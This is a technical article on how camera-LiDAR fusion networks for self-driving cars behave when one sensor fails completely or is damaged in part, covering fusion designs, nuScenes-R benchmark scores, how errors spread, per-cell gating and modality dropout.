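# Camera and LiDAR fusion when one sensor is damaged: whole-sensor faults and localised faults in self-driving cars

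## How cameras and LiDAR are combined, and the ways they fail

Camera-LiDAR fusion combines camera images and laser range measurements in one network to detect the objects around a self-driving car or to plan its path. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and calculates the distance to a surface from the returning light. Engineers train most fusion networks on recordings in which both sensors work, but on the road a cable can lose power, mud can land on a lens, and fog can block part of the laser light. These problems often affect one sensor more than the other, which is called asymmetric degradation. It ranges from the loss of an entire sensor to a smear across the corner of one image.

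In much of the work on robustness, researchers train networks to handle the total loss of a sensor, often by removing one at random during training. A network that has learned to work without LiDAR may still perform badly when the LiDAR fails in only one direction. How much this training helps with such partial faults depends a good deal on where the network combines the camera and LiDAR data.

### What each sensor supplies

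A camera records colour and brightness on a dense grid of pixels, which helps identify objects, but a network has to infer distance from the image. LiDAR measures distance directly but returns only sparse points. The cars used to record *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) carried a typical pairing of six 1600 × 900 pixel cameras and one spinning 32-beam LiDAR, accurate to 2 cm at ranges up to 70 m. With a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of camera features line up with a laser point, according to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022).

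Some information reaches the car through only one modality (one kind of sensor data). Only cameras capture the colour of a traffic light or the lettering on a sign. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* that a driving network that reads only LiDAR cannot tell the phase of a traffic light. Distance can be estimated from camera images, but LiDAR measures it more accurately. Caesar and colleagues compared an image-only detector, MonoDIS, with a LiDAR-only one, PointPillars. MonoDIS misplaced objects by an average of 74 cm, compared with 52 cm for PointPillars, and misjudged their speed by 1.55 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s. However, MonoDIS did much better on bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser points.

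### Three fusion designs

The simplest design, called late fusion, runs two complete detectors side by side, one on images and one on laser points, then merges their lists of 3D boxes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, credit this design with robustness to the loss of either input, since each detector works without the other. However, the merging step usually blocks training signals, so engineers cannot easily tune the two detectors jointly, and they have three modules to maintain. Yu and colleagues also use late fusion to set a minimum standard, which is that a fusion network that loses one sensor should do no worse than a network built for the remaining sensor alone. If it does worse, they argue, engineers should return to late fusion.

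The other designs merge features, the numbers that a network computes from raw sensor data and passes to its later stages. Fusing this early lets the network combine weak evidence from both sensors. For example, a vague shape in the image and four laser points in the same spot may together be enough to detect a pedestrian.

BEVFusion places camera and LiDAR features on one top-down grid around the car, called the bird's-eye view (BEV). Liu and colleagues built it because earlier methods attached image features to individual LiDAR points and discarded every image feature without a matching point. The network works in six steps.

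1. Encode. Separate networks turn images and laser points into features. Each image, shrunk to 256 × 704 pixels, becomes a grid of 32 × 88 feature vectors. The LiDAR network sorts its points into small boxes of space, 7.5 cm wide, and computes features for those.
2. Lift. Each image feature belongs somewhere along a ray leaving the camera, at an unknown depth. The network divides the ray into 118 depths between 1 and 60 m and predicts a probability for each. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced this step with a simple rule: the point at depth d receives the feature vector c multiplied by the probability α of that depth. If the network puts 0.8 on 20 m and 0.2 on 20.5 m, the two points receive 0.8c and 0.2c, and the rest of the ray stays empty. If it has no idea of the depth, it smears c along the whole ray.
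3. Pool. Six cameras yield 6 × 32 × 88 × 118 points, about two million. The network drops each into a ground cell, for instance 0.4 m wide, and adds up whatever falls into the same cell at any height. It flattens the LiDAR features onto the ground plane as well.
4. Concatenate. In every cell the network joins the camera vector and the LiDAR vector end to end.
5. Convolve. A few convolutional layers compute new features for each cell from that cell and its neighbours. This corrects small misalignments that wrong depth estimates have caused.
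6. Detect. One output layer marks likely object centres for each class, and others estimate size, rotation and velocity.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, write steps 4 and 5 as F = E(F_cam ⊕ F_lidar), where ⊕ joins the two vectors and E is the convolutional stage. E applies the same learned weights to healthy and damaged features, and it mixes neighbouring cells, which is one way damage can spread. Step 3 assigns camera points to cells using the calibration, the stored record of where each camera sits and which way it points. Liu and colleagues compute that assignment once, in advance, so if a camera later shifts on its mount, its features land in the wrong cells.

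Two different networks published in 2022 are called BEVFusion. The other one was introduced by Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *BEVFusion*, so "MIT BEVFusion" is a clearer label for the one described above.

*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) starts from candidate objects, each represented by an object query, which pairs a position with a vector describing the possible object. A LiDAR network computes BEV features and uses them to produce a heatmap for each object class, where high values mark likely object centres. The strongest local peaks become the queries. The first decoder layer updates each query with information from the LiDAR features through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on how well each feature matches the query. The layer then outputs an initial box for each query.

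The network then projects each box into the camera image that shows it, and a second decoder layer gathers image features for the same query. A mask keeps this layer's attention near the projected box by multiplying the attention weight at image position (i, j) by exp(−[(i − cx)² + (j − cy)²] / σr²). Here (cx, cy) is the projected centre of the box, r is the radius of a circle around its projected corners, and σ is a constant that scales the mask's width. The network computes the final box from the query, which now holds information from both sensors.

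Because of this order, detection depends more on LiDAR than on the cameras. If the cameras fail, the initial LiDAR boxes remain, but if the LiDAR fails, the heatmap has no real peaks and no query starts where an object is. Bai and colleagues added a second heatmap, guided by images, to catch objects that LiDAR misses, but it also needs LiDAR because it places image features on the grid by attention with LiDAR features. Liang and colleagues objected that fusion built on LiDAR queries cannot produce any prediction after a LiDAR malfunction, minor or major. That is too strong for minor malfunctions, since a LiDAR that covers half the scene still produces peaks in that half.

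Queries need not begin with LiDAR or depend on it. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector that sends each query to one of three decoders. One decoder reads camera features, another reads LiDAR features, and the third reads both.

### Whole-sensor, localised and frame-wide faults

A whole-sensor fault leaves a modality with no usable data anywhere. The most obvious cause is a loss of power. A failed sensor can still produce output, however. Tao and colleagues simulate total camera failure as a black frame, a white frame or a frame of snow-like noise, and a jammed LiDAR as a frame of spurious returns.

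A localised fault destroys or corrupts the data from a limited region and leaves the rest usable. Mud on a camera lens hides a patch of the image. Mud on the dome of a LiDAR blocks a wedge of the surroundings that widens with distance from the car. The failure of one camera out of six also counts as localised, because the other five still cover their parts of the surroundings.

Frame-wide degradation makes all of a modality's data worse without removing it. Vibration blurs the camera image. Fog thins out the LiDAR points, to a degree that varies with distance, and adds false returns close to the sensor. Vibration can also shift a camera on its mount, which leaves the image sharp but makes each pixel's assumed position in the world slightly wrong.

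Published work does not always separate whole-sensor, frame-wide and localised faults. Tao and colleagues divide faults into global and local, which puts a dead camera in the same group as a blurred one. Kumar and colleagues use "occlusion" both for blurring patches of an image, with masks taken from real dirty lenses, and for deleting laser points at random over the whole scene. When they compare camera and LiDAR damage, they are therefore also comparing a localised fault with a frame-wide one.

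Tao and colleagues' simulator outputs a mask M with each corrupted frame. M holds one value per cell, from 0 for intact to 1 for destroyed, and the severity K is the mean of M as a percentage. K is 30% if mud destroys 30% of an image and leaves the rest clean, but also if dusk gives every pixel a mask value of 0.3. Both can happen in their training data, where K ranges from 5% to 30% for lens debris and from 30% to 65% for low light. K therefore doesn't show where the damage is, which only M records. Both values are available only in simulation, so a car on the road has to estimate the mask from the damaged data.

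### mAP and NDS

Many experiments on these faults use nuScenes, a dataset that Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with objects marked by 3D boxes twice per second. Researchers usually test on 150 of these scenes, which contain roughly 122,000 objects within range, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

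The first of its two standard scores, mean average precision (mAP), measures how well a detector finds objects. A detection is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, measured on the ground. The detector gives each box a confidence score. Accepting less confident boxes finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually lets in more false ones (lower precision). Average precision is the normalised area under the curve of precision against recall, leaving out the region where either is below 10%. mAP is the mean of average precision over ten object classes and four settings of the allowed distance (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m).

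The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes. It uses five average errors e, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))] / 10

For MonoDIS, Caesar and colleagues give an mAP of 0.304 and errors of 0.74, 0.26, 0.55, 1.55 and 0.13. The velocity error exceeds 1, so it adds nothing to the score. The other four add 0.26 + 0.74 + 0.45 + 0.87 = 2.32, so NDS is (1.52 + 2.32) / 10 = 0.384, which papers usually print as 38.4. PointPillars has almost the same mAP, 30.5, but a higher NDS, 45.3, mainly because LiDAR gives it better positions and speeds. Under a fault, NDS tends to fall less than mAP because half of it is based only on the boxes that the detector still gets right.

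One nuScenes scoring rule favours LiDAR. It excludes objects with no LiDAR or radar return, so a detector's score does not improve when it finds an object that only the cameras could see.

### nuScenes-R: clean recordings with simulated faults

nuScenes itself contains too little severe fog, rain and lens dirt for controlled tests, as Kumar and colleagues note, so researchers damage clean recordings on purpose. Yu and colleagues built nuScenes-R in this way. Their toolkit alters the images, the laser points or the calibration, and covers seven faults.

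| Fault | Physical cause | Simulation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited LiDAR field of view | A LiDAR that only faces forward, or an object covering it | Keep the points within 90° or 60° on either side of straight ahead, or none | Localised; whole-sensor if no points remain |
| LiDAR object failure | Surfaces that reflect little laser light, such as a black car in rain | Delete all points on an object, with probability 0.5 | Localised |
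| Missing camera | A damaged or covered camera | Remove one image, or all except the front one | Localised |
| Lens occlusion | Dirt or opaque liquid on the lens | Paste mud spots onto the images | Localised |
| Spatial misalignment | Vibration, a loose mount | Rotate each camera's calibration by up to 5° and shift it | Frame-wide |
| LiDAR stuck | An unstable computer, a bad or overloaded connection | Repeat the previous LiDAR frame in half of all frames | Frame-wide |
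| Camera stuck | The same | Repeat the previous images in half of all frames | Frame-wide |

Yu and colleagues sprayed real mud on transparent film, photographed the film against a white background and cut out the spots. In the misalignment case, a sideways rotation of 5° moves an object 20 m away by about 1.75 m. The paper contradicts itself on the LiDAR's field of view. Its method section describes the toolkit as dropping the points inside the stated angle, but its results give the same angle as the visible range. The falling scores fit the second reading, which Park and colleagues also adopt. Under that reading, a setting of 60° to each side leaves the LiDAR with a third of its full-circle view.

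The labels stay unchanged, because a car is still on the street when its LiDAR points are removed from the data, and a detector that misses it scores lower. The toolkit applies one fault at a time, so nuScenes-R never combines mud on a lens with a blocked LiDAR. It also applies the fault throughout the test data, although Yu and colleagues say that such cases are rare in traffic. The scores therefore measure performance when a fault is present, without accounting for how often it occurs. nuScenes-R does not include fog, snow or glare, but nuScenes-C, a separate benchmark with 27 types of corruption, does.

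Yu and colleagues summarise the results with a robustness ratio, R, which is the average score under faults divided by the score on clean data. For TransFusion, they report an average mAP of 52.8 under faults and an mAP of 66.9 on clean data, so R = 52.8 / 66.9 = 0.79.

R values from different papers are rarely comparable, and even this one needs a correction. The individual scores in the same paper show that the 52.8 average covers only six faults, omitting LiDAR object failure. With all seven, the average is 50.2 and R is 0.75. Park and colleagues start from the same clean score for TransFusion but get an R of 0.54, because they average over five faults, including the loss of every laser point and the blanking of all six camera images. A poor clean score can also inflate R. When Park and colleagues gave MoME its three decoders but no routing between them, R rose to 1.13 because mAP on clean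 data was only 33.4, compared with 70.3 for their single-decoder baseline.

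## How a faulty reading spreads through fusion

A camera with mud on its lens keeps sending images, and its encoder turns them into features in the usual format. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair Before You Fuse* that corrupted data can then pass through a detector even though neither sensor appears to be missing. How far the corruption spreads depends on what the later stages compute.

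In an example with invented numbers, a grid of 100 BEV cells, ten across and ten deep, covers the ground ahead of the car. Both sensors supply evidence in the nearest 80 cells. In the two farthest rows, which contain the other 20, the laser points are too sparse and only the camera supplies evidence. Mud on the lens corrupts the camera features in one column of 10 cells running away from the car, including two cells in the camera-only rows.

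### One image patch, many cells

The damage forms a column because the lifting step spreads each image feature along its viewing ray. In MIT BEVFusion, each feature covers 8 × 8 pixels, so a mud spot of 80 × 80 pixels covers 100 features. The lifting step places each feature at 118 depths, producing 11,800 points. If the camera is level, features above one another in the image lie in the same horizontal direction, so these points share 1,180 positions on the ground. They form a strip that starts 1 m from the camera and widens until it ends 60 m away.

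An uncertain depth estimate spreads a faint trace of the mud along the whole strip. A confident estimate, such as 5 m, puts nearly all of the muddy feature in one place, where it may resemble an object. In both cases, if the mud hides a car, the cell where the car is gets no image evidence of it.

Pooling then makes the damage harder to remove, because it adds healthy features from above and below the mud spot into the same cells. In this example the spot takes up 10 of the 32 feature rows, so 22 clean features in each image column share the strip with the muddy ones. After the sum, a weight on the cell can only reduce the clean and muddy features together. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026), which combines cameras with LiDAR and radar for bad weather, avoids this problem by weighting the image features before lifting them.

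LiDAR points have measured positions, so a LiDAR fault does not spread along a viewing ray. However, some networks use LiDAR depths to place image features, so a LiDAR fault can also corrupt data from a healthy camera.

### Averaging, convolution and attention

Let C(x) and L(x) be the camera and LiDAR features in cell x, and let e(x) be the error that the mud adds to C(x). The simplest way to combine the two is a fixed average:

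F(x) = ½C(x) + ½L(x)

The fused feature is then wrong by ½e(x). In the illustration, 10 cells are wrong and 90 are unaffected. Averaging halves the error but also gives the correct LiDAR reading only half the weight. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a risk of diluting the more reliable sensor. It replaces the equal weights with learned ones, one pair for each feature channel, so the network can rely on LiDAR for some channels and the camera for others. Each channel's weights are the same in every cell and stay fixed after training, so a feature corrupted by mud gets the same weight as a clean one.

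Concatenation followed by convolution uses more weights and also reads the neighbouring cells:

F(x) = b + Σ [W_C(δ) C(x + δ) + W_L(δ) L(x + δ)]

Here δ runs over the cell and its neighbours, W_C and W_L are learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The error in the result is Σ W_C(δ) e(x + δ). The network may shrink or amplify the error, depending on these fixed weights.

The 10 wrong cells in the illustration are a minimum, counted before convolution spreads the error to other cells. After one convolution over 3 × 3 cells, the muddy column can influence the columns on either side, or 30 cells in total. After a second, it can influence 50. The area of input that can influence one output value is called its receptive field, and it grows faster in real networks because they shrink the grid between layers. Philion and Fidler's network has cells of 0.5 m, and its first BEV layer spans 7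 cells, or 3.5 m. The later layers' kernel sizes and strides give a value at the coarsest resolution a receptive field 107 cells wide, more than 50 m. Most of the influence usually comes from near the centre of that area, so one mud spot does not necessarily ruin the whole grid.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a faulty reading spreading through fusion. An optimised pattern on the road made one fusion network miss nearby objects, while another network detected them as before.

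Attention computes its weights afresh for every input, so in principle it could ignore the mud. For a query q, the output is:

z = Σ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

The network computes a key k, of length d, and a value v from each feature. The weight aⱼ depends on how well the query matches the key. The formula has no term for the sensor's condition. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) adds one by multiplying the attention output by a confidence score for the sensor.

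Suppose a query is matched against one LiDAR feature and one camera feature, and both have a match score of 1. Each gets a weight of 0.5. If mud lowers the camera's score to −1, its weight falls to 0.12 and attention suppresses most of the fault. But if the edge of the mud looks like the outline of a car and raises the score to 3, the weight rises to 0.88. Attention can therefore reduce an error or make it worse, depending on what the corrupted feature resembles.

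*ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines cameras with stored satellite images to map road markings, and describes two further ways an error can spread. When all queries read from one shared pool of features, corrupted camera evidence can reach any of them, including queries for objects that the mud does not cover. Decoders also usually add each layer's output to the query that entered it. This residual connection can bring back information that the layer had just suppressed, so Kim and colleagues left one out.

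These formulas show where an error can spread but not how much it reduces accuracy. In the corruption tests of *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), methods that fuse by attention or averaging were the most stable, even though neither formula includes a measure of sensor health.

### From the grid to the planned path

Many driving networks compress the grid before they plan. Tao and colleagues' network uses global average pooling, which averages the camera features over a grid of 5 × 22 cells and the LiDAR features over a grid of 8 × 8. This leaves one vector of 512 numbers per sensor. The network merges the two vectors into one and uses it to predict four waypoints, the positions the car should reach next.

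If a planner pooled the 100 cells of the illustration in the same way, the muddy column would shift the camera average by (1/100) Σ e(x), which is a tenth of the average error in the muddy cells. The shift is small, but it affects every waypoint, and the planner can't undo it because the average doesn't show which cells were bad. In Tao and colleagues' network, each waypoint is the previous one plus a predicted offset, so errors in the same direction accumulate. If each offset is 10 cm too far to the left, the fourth waypoint is 40 cm off.

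Pooling of this kind is a design choice. Philion and Fidler keep the grid and compute a cost for each cell. Their planner adds up the costs along each of about 1,000 candidate paths and picks the cheapest:

p(path) ∝ exp(−Σ cost(x)), summed over the cells x on that path

Here a wrong cell changes the scores only of paths that cross it. That limits the damage, although convolution has already widened the muddy strip. The effect can still be serious if the strip lies straight ahead. The car could leave a clear lane because the mud looks like an obstacle, or treat a blocked lane as clear because the mud hides a real one.

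### Why an empty input can do harm

A dead sensor can cause errors in fusion even though it supplies no false evidence. A network that concatenates features needs a fixed number of inputs, so engineers usually fill the gap with zeros, which later layers may process as real feature values instead of missing data.

An output channel might compute 0.6c + 0.4l − 0.7 from a camera value c and a LiDAR value l, and replace negative results with zero. When both sensors detect an object, c = l = 1 and the output is 0.3. If the camera fails and c drops to 0, the sum is −0.3 and the output is zero. The LiDAR still detects the object, but the output no longer reflects this because the network learned the constant −0.7 from data in which the camera also contributed. Layers that rescale their input can make this worse. If a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 during training, the layer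 turns an input of 0 into −4, a value it rarely or never produced in training.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) call this a severe distribution shift and offer it as one possible explanation for how unreliable LiDAR features get into later layers. Wang and colleagues avoid the placeholder by averaging features from only the available sensors, so F(x) = L(x) when the camera is gone. This works only if the system detects that the camera is gone. A muddy camera still counts as available and keeps its usual weight.

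Zeros in a LiDAR grid are also ambiguous, because an empty cell may be open road or a place the laser could not reach. *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017) explains that convolutional networks struggle to learn the difference because the number of possible patterns of observed and missing inputs grows exponentially with kernel size. A 3 × 3 kernel has 2⁹ = 512 patterns and a 5 × 5 kernel has more than 33 million. Supplying a map of the missing inputs as an extra channel did not solve the problem. Modality dropout, which removes one sensor at random during training, accustoms later layers only to a completely empty grid, but a grid with a hole in it produces different patterns around the edge of the hole.

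### One trust value for a damaged part

A common remedy is a gate, a learned weight that reduces the influence of features that seem unreliable. Some gates use a single trust value t for a whole sensor and replace C(x) with t·C(x). Others compute a separate value for each cell and use g(x)·C(x). The illustration shows how much this difference matters, assuming that both gates detect the damage perfectly and reduce the weight to zero in response, and that LiDAR alone is good enough in the nearest 80 cells.

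| | Mud affects 10 cells | Camera is dead |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10 cells receive bad camera features | All 100 cells receive invalid camera features |
| One gate for the whole camera | 20 cells have no evidence | 20 cells have no evidence |
| One gate per cell | 2 cells have no evidence | 20 cells have no evidence |

Closing the whole camera when there is mud on the lens removes the bad features, but it also discards the camera's features in 18 clean cells where the car has no other evidence. The two gates perform identically when the camera is dead, so an experiment that only switches sensors off cannot show whether a network could handle the mud.

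A partly closed gate doesn't solve this. If the network reduces the camera's weight to 0.9 because 10% of the cells are bad, 90% of the error stays in the muddy cells and the 90 healthy cells lose a tenth of their signal. Tao and colleagues make the same objection to methods that assign one trust value to a sensor or classify the scene as a whole. Such a value may correctly indicate a fault, but not which cells to ignore. Zhang and colleagues' network has the same problem because it combines two sets of image features with a single mixing value. They acknowledge this limitation and propose values that vary by location. MoME falls between using one value for everything and varying it by location, since it selects a decoder for each object query based on the features in a small window around it.

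A single trust value is also a poor detector of local damage, because networks usually calculate it from a statistic over the whole grid. Suppose a grid has 100 camera cells, and their average activation when healthy is typically 1.0 but varies from 0.8 on an empty road to 1.2 at a busy junction. A dead camera lowers the average to 0, far outside the normal range. If only 10 cells go blank, the average falls to 0.9, which is normal for a fairly quiet street.

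Other statistics have different weaknesses. Tao and colleagues base their trust value on the lower quartile of estimated damage. If 100 cells are sorted from least to most damaged, this is roughly the 25th value, so damage to 10 cells leaves it unchanged. They chose it because their network has a second gate for individual cells. The maximum rises when a single cell is bad, but it does not show whether one cell is bad or a hundred.

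Tao and colleagues' measurements mostly fit this account. Total signal loss lowered camera trust by 0.11 and LiDAR trust by 0.47. Simulated lens dirt at 59% severity lowered camera trust by only 0.02, although the average estimate of damage rose to almost 12 times its clean level. The size of a fault also matters, as a blocked LiDAR wedge at 64% severity lowered trust by 0.33. Low light affects the whole image but lowered camera trust by only 0.01, so a global statistic can also miss a frame-wide fault.

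### The difficulty of estimating local damage

Gating each cell separately depends on knowing which cells are bad. A system can detect a dead sensor simply by noticing that no data have arrived for a fraction of a second. Mapping which pixels to trust is harder, because road recordings rarely include such a map for a network to learn from.

Park, Jeong and Yoon first let the network learn the confidence map while it learned to detect objects, and found that the resulting maps can make detection worse. They then labelled images as clean, partly covered or fully covered, and used the clean and fully covered ones to train a comparison between image features and LiDAR-radar features at the same location. A poor match suggests that the image is unreliable there. The comparison provides training labels only for pixels onto which a LiDAR or radar feature projects, so the network has to generalise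 from these to nearby unlabelled pixels. In the illustration, the unlabelled pixels would include the 20 camera-only cells, where a wrong decision would do the most harm. Small calibration errors can also pair a feature with the wrong pixel, so they search a window of 5 × 5 positions for the best match.

Simulated damage provides labels more directly. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) delete laser points from clean scans and use the fraction that remains in each cell as the target for their reliability map. They use an average over the grid to correct scene-wide shifts and a map of individual cells to handle local LiDAR faults. Even with these labels, they needed an extra training term that pulls the map towards 1 on clean data, because otherwise it could drift to a uniform value or collapse towards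 zero.

Kim and colleagues need no damage labels. They weight each source by r(x), its own highest class probability in that cell. Written for camera and LiDAR, the rule is:

F(x) = [r_C(x) C(x) + r_L(x) L(x)] / [r_C(x) + r_L(x) + ε]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. As r_C approaches zero, so does the camera's contribution to that cell. But r measures how confident a prediction is, and a network can make a confident prediction from a smear of mud. Evidence about particular objects might help, but fusion needs a reliability value for each cell before the network has detected any objects, as *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.

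Partly because of this uncertainty, designers do not always let gates close completely. Park, Jeong and Yoon's gate keeps 20% of the signal from a pixel it rates as completely unreliable, and Tao and colleagues keep each sensor's trust value at 0.15 or above. This preserves some useful data when the gate is wrong, but it also lets some corrupted data through.

An imperfect per-cell gate can still be better than closing the whole camera. If it misses half of the muddy cells and wrongly closes 10% of the healthy ones, 5 muddy cells in the illustration still get through. About 3 camera-only cells lose their evidence, compared with 20 if the whole camera is closed. But the gate also makes mistakes when the lens is clean, which is most of the time. At the same 10% error rate, it would remove evidence from 2 camera-only cells in every clean frame, while a health flag that stays off would remove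 none.

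## One sensor stops completely

After a complete outage, the system has to detect objects with the remaining sensor alone. Most fusion networks can do this when the cameras fail, but not when the LiDAR fails. The system doesn't need a map of the damaged cells, because the whole sensor is out.

### Losing the LiDAR and losing the cameras

Park and colleagues compiled nuScenes-R mAP scores for ten fusion networks under LiDAR and camera outages. They simulated the LiDAR outage by deleting every laser point and the camera outage by setting all six camera images to zero.

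| Network | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 67.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| MIT BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
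| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

Without LiDAR, the first six networks detect almost nothing, although six working cameras still cover the whole scene. Without cameras, they keep between 77% and 92% of their mAP. The last four networks, which were trained with one sensor missing part of the time, still score 35 to 43 mAP without LiDAR. In the same results, the camera-only detector DETR3D scores 34.9 and the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint scores 56.2.

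Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because groups report different scores for the same network. For MIT BEVFusion without cameras, Park and colleagues report 58.8, Zhang and colleagues 56.2, and Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, 61.8. The collapse without LiDAR is much better established, since all three groups found it and Yu and colleagues had already measured exactly 0 for TransFusion and two older fusion networks in 2022.

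### Why losing the LiDAR is worse

TransFusion collapses without LiDAR partly because its object queries start from LiDAR, but a network whose queries don't depend on LiDAR can also fail. CMT, presented in *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), starts its queries at points spread through the space around the car. After ordinary training, it still scored 0.0 mAP on cameras alone, compared with 48.7 on LiDAR alone.

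A second cause is ordinary training, in which both sensors are always present. Training corrects only the errors that remain after both have contributed, so if the LiDAR features already locate a car accurately, the camera branch has little error left to learn from. Zhang and colleagues call this over-reliance on one sensor "modality dominance".

Wang and colleagues measured this effect with UniBEV. They kept both sensors in half of the training samples and removed one sensor in the other half. When they removed only the cameras, the network never trained on cameras alone, and it scored 3.0 mAP when tested with cameras alone. When they removed only the LiDAR, the network never trained on LiDAR alone, but it still scored 45.5 mAP when tested with LiDAR alone. So the network can learn to work from LiDAR alone even if the cameras are always present in training, but it can't learn to work from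 cameras alone if the LiDAR is always present.

Which sensor matters more depends on the task. Ge and colleagues also tested map segmentation, in which a network labels the ground as drivable area, crossing, walkway, stop line, car park or lane divider. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the six classes. Cameras do better on this task because much of the information comes from painted road markings. The camera-only version of MIT BEVFusion scores 56.6 and the LiDAR-only version 48.6. The fused version scores 62.7, which falls to 36.7 without LiDAR and to 4.1 without cameras. This is the reverse of the detection result, and it suggests that fusion networks come to depend on whichever sensor provides most of the information the task requires.

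A third cause is that some networks can't use the camera alone, because they need LiDAR depths to place image features on the BEV grid. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately in Grace-BEV, which has one image pathway guided by LiDAR and another that needs only images. Without LiDAR, the network scored 0.0 mAP when they forced it to use the guided pathway and 31.6 mAP when they forced it to use the image-only one.

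Even a perfect fallback to the remaining sensor would lose a lot of accuracy, because camera-only detectors mostly score 35 to 41 mAP on nuScenes and LiDAR-only detectors 56 to 65. When a fusion detector falls from 68 mAP to zero after losing LiDAR, the drop to around 40 reflects the limits of cameras alone, and the rest comes from the network's design and training.

### When only some cameras fail

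A car is more likely to lose one camera than all six at once. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues removed each camera in turn, then all of them except the front one. The LiDAR worked throughout.

| Network | All cameras | One camera missing | Front camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 45.8 to 55.2 | 17.5 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 41.3 to 45.8 | 31.6 |
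| TransFusion | 66.9 | 65.3 to 66.4 | 64.4 |

MVX-Net attaches image features to individual laser points. With five cameras gone, most points carry blank image features, which probably explains why the network does so badly even though the laser scan is intact. Its score of 17.5 is less than a third of what CenterPoint achieves from LiDAR alone. On Waymo, another driving dataset, MVX-Net lost much less, falling from 59.7 to 54.3 with only the front camera working. The loss therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network.

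TransFusion's performance hardly drops when the cameras fail, but Yu and colleagues suspect that this is because it makes little use of them. Adding cameras had raised its NDS by only 1.5 points. A small drop is therefore not always a sign of good fusion, since the network may have gained little from the failed sensor.

CMT gains a lot from its cameras but still tolerates losing one. It scores 70.3 mAP with both sensors, and its LiDAR-only version scores 62.4. Yan and colleagues found that removing a single camera lowered its NDS by an average of 0.7 points. The drop was largest for the front camera, at 1.1 points, followed by the back camera, at 0.8, which they attribute to these cameras' longer range or wider view.

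### The healthy-sensor criterion

If S is a detection score, Yu and colleagues' minimum standard for fusion amounts to two conditions:

S(fusion without LiDAR) ≥ S(camera-only network)

S(fusion without cameras) ≥ S(LiDAR-only network)

The comparison is fair only if both networks use the same encoders, image size and training. Otherwise a fusion network can pass just because the single-sensor network has a weaker image encoder. The table below uses each network's own single-sensor versions where its designers tested them. The single-sensor scores for MIT BEVFusion come from Ge and colleagues, and the one for TransFusion from Yan and colleagues.

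| Network | Fusion without LiDAR | Camera-only version | Fusion without cameras | LiDAR-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.0 | none | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| MIT BEVFusion | 0.2 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 64.7 |
| UniBEV | 35.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| CMT | 38.3 | 40.6 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| MetaBEV | 39.0 | 49.4 | 63.6 | 64.2 |

TransFusion and MIT BEVFusion fail both conditions. Without cameras, they score 61.6 and 58.8, which are lower than the LiDAR-only scores, although they look respectable on their own.

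UniBEV is the best-controlled test because Wang and colleagues trained all three versions in the same way. It falls 1.9 points short of the camera condition and exceeds the LiDAR condition by 0.4 points. CMT falls just short of both.

How well MetaBEV copes with losing its LiDAR depends on what it is compared with. Ge and colleagues stress that it still beats the camera-only BEVFusion (39.0 against 35.6). But it scores about 10 points less than MetaBEV's own camera-only version, which scored 49.4. The size of that shortfall is uncertain because 49.4 is surprisingly high: the other camera-only detectors in the same comparison scored between 35.6 and 41.7.

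MoME's scores of 42.5 and 63.6 would pass both conditions against CMT's single-sensor versions. The comparison is reasonable because MoME builds on CMT, but Yan and colleagues used two image encoders for CMT, and MoME uses the stronger one, which could explain part of its lead on cameras.

Engineers could also meet the criterion without robust fusion, by storing a camera-only detector in the car and switching to it when the LiDAR stops sending data. A complete outage is easy to notice, so the switch is relatively easy. Wang and colleagues prefer a single network because the car then does not have to load a second set of weights in an emergency. This is a practical advantage, but the accuracy figures alone are not yet a reason to choose a single network.

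### Modality dropout

The usual remedy is modality dropout, in which engineers remove one sensor's data from some training examples but leave the labels unchanged. The network still has to find every object, so the camera branch can no longer rely on LiDAR for positions.

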